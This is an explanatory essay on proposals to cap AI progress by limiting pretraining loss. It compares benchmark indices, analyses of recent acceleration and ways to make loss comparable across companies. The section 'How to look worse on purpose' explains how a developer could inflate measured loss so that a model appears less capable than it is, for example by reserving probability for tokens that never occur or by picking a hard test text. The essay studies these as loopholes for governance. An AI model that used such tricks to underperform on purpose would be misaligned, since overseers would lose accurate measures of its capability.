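GPT-4o and o1 predict OpenAI's code equally well, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its public index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so this gap equals roughly a year of progress. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 opened after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the even larger gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

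A limit on loss would have put some of these models in the wrong order. If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, OpenAI could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Pachocki conceded that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. His proposal could still slow progress if later training depends heavily on the quality of the pretrained model. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the strength of this dependence by studying 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's public index from its release date and the loss of its pretrained version. The formula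 explained 90% of the variance in the scores.

At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75% for the share that would remain. This assumes that the result holds for the leading companies' models, which he considers far from certain. One reason to expect a smaller slowdown is that the developers of the 19 models were free to improve pretraining, while companies under a cap could not and would have more money and staff for everything else.

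The extra ability may also be uneven across domains. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can check the answers, so two models with the same loss could be equally good at biology but very different at programming. A limit on loss therefore wouldn't cap ability at the same level in every domain.

### How to look worse on purpose

Companies normally want good test results, and much of benchmark design guards against inflated scores. A limit on loss would reverse the incentive because a company close to the limit would benefit from appearing to predict text badly.

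In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, because it gives the right token zero probability. The model could still be arbitrarily capable. A less obvious trick is to have the model reserve a tenth of its probability for tokens that never occur. This multiplies every other probability by 0.9 and raises the loss by −ln 0.9, or 0.105. A model with a true loss of 0.76 would then measure about 0.87, slightly better than GPT-4.5, although the trick would never change its first choice of token.

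An inspector who could see all the probabilities would easily catch that. The inspector would find it harder to object if a company chose an unusually unpredictable part of its code as the test, or pretrained a model on less code and taught it programming later, because either choice could have an innocent explanation.

### Has progress sped up?

A number that can't be compared between companies may still show whether one company is moving faster than before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from a model at 0.76 to a successor at 0.70 would take under five months at the newer rate, compared with almost three years at the older one.

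It is less clear how to interpret the change. The pseudonymous writer gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the rate before the break was unusually slow and the rate after it includes catching up, so neither is a good guide to the future. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation fairly well, since loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape may be an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test text is small.

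Equal falls in loss also may not be equal advances. Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, and Pachocki says nobody knows where it is. On OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, and the company uses an internal index to help judge this. It introduced the index in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on those evaluations. Anthropic built the index with Epoch's software and added its own benchmarks. It can plot each model's score against time and look for a point where the line becomes steeper.

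Anthropic's internal scores don't match Epoch's because they come from different tests. According to a companion page, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data. Few models have taken both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the link between the two sets is weak. Epoch AI's automatically updated list has 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The scores are sometimes close, as with o1, which has 142.5 on Anthropic's scale and 142.7 on Epoch's. But o3 has 149 and 147.1, a difference of about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year. The difference could be larger for Anthropic's newest models, which the internal benchmarks are presumably meant to separate.

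Whether Anthropic's own trend line bends, and by how much, depends partly on which models are plotted. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws a METR graph of Anthropic's index in several ways, such as with only public models or only the largest model of each period. The recent trend was about 29 points a year. One version fitted the data well with a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, which would be a real acceleration but less than a doubling. Counting the jump as part of the slope would give a higher figure.

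We can't tell from a steeper line what caused it, either. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running thread that began in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The same change in training methods could have reached Anthropic a year later, though many people attributed its faster progress to AI systems helping to build AI. If so, the progress is still real, but it isn't a sign that AI has started to speed up its own development.

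### What would make the number comparable?

Some of the obstacles to a shared number are technical, and the lack of common units is the easiest to fix. Companies could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. The two models with losses of 0.80 and 1.00 per token would then both have a loss of 0.20 per character, as they should. Ivanov normalised his 19 models' losses to make them independent of tokens.

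A common text is harder to set up. It has to be new to every model, since a model that saw it in training could partly recite it. Ivanov used texts newer than any of his models' training data, but future models will train on those texts, so someone would have to keep replacing them. Each new text will be a little easier or harder than the last. To keep the limit equally strict, testers would have to run the same models on the old and new texts and convert the scores, as exam boards do with new versions of a test.

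Companies that won't share a text could still link their private ones. Each could run the same downloadable models on its own code and publish the results. In this invented example, losses are already per character, multiplied by four to give numbers of a familiar size:

| Model | Loss on company A's code | Loss on company B's code |
|---|---|---|
| Open model 1 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Open model 2 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
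| Agreed limit | 0.70 | 0.80 |

From one open model to the other, the score falls by 0.10 with company A's code and by 0.12 with company B's. By linear extrapolation, a limit of 0.70 for company A corresponds to 0.80 for company B. If both companies used 0.70, B could continue much longer before it had to stop.

The method has two weaknesses. The limit lies above the open models' scores, so the conversion assumes the line stays straight beyond them. Each company has also probably trained its own models on code in its house style, which gives them an advantage on its test that open models lack.

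The hardest technical requirement is to show how the number relates to abilities in each domain. OpenAI's test text is all code. Ivanov found that losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix closely tracked each other, which suggests that the choice of test text matters little for general models. Losses on individual collections of text didn't always track each other as closely, and a model built mainly for biology might not fit the pattern.

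Adding biology papers to the test would require deciding how much weight to give them. Suppose model X has a loss of 0.70 on code and 1.90 on biology papers, and model Y has 0.80 and 1.70. With equal weights, Y has the lower average loss, 1.25 against 1.30. If code counts for 80%, X has the lower average, 0.94 against 0.98. Separate limits for the two kinds of text would avoid the weights, but someone would have to decide which biology loss indicates as much danger as a code loss of 0.70. Researchers could answer that only by testing what models at each loss can do in each domain after the best available later training, and by repeating the tests as training methods improve.

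Kaplan would use several measures instead of one, which according to oaoage cover overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Another option is to limit computing power, which at least has the same unit in every company and domain. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest restricting the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. They want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that companies can't escape by relabelling their work. But researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, prefers perplexity to computing power because it reflects such gains.

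Even with better statistics, outsiders would have to trust the loss a company reports, because the public rarely gets access to a leading company's pretrained model and so can't measure the loss themselves. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks. Kaplan's post, however, mentions evaluators working inside the companies. Such evaluators would have to run the test on the raw probabilities and confirm from training records that they had the right model. They could report only whether the model had passed the limit, which would also ease Pachocki's worry that publishing exact losses shows competitors where a company stands.
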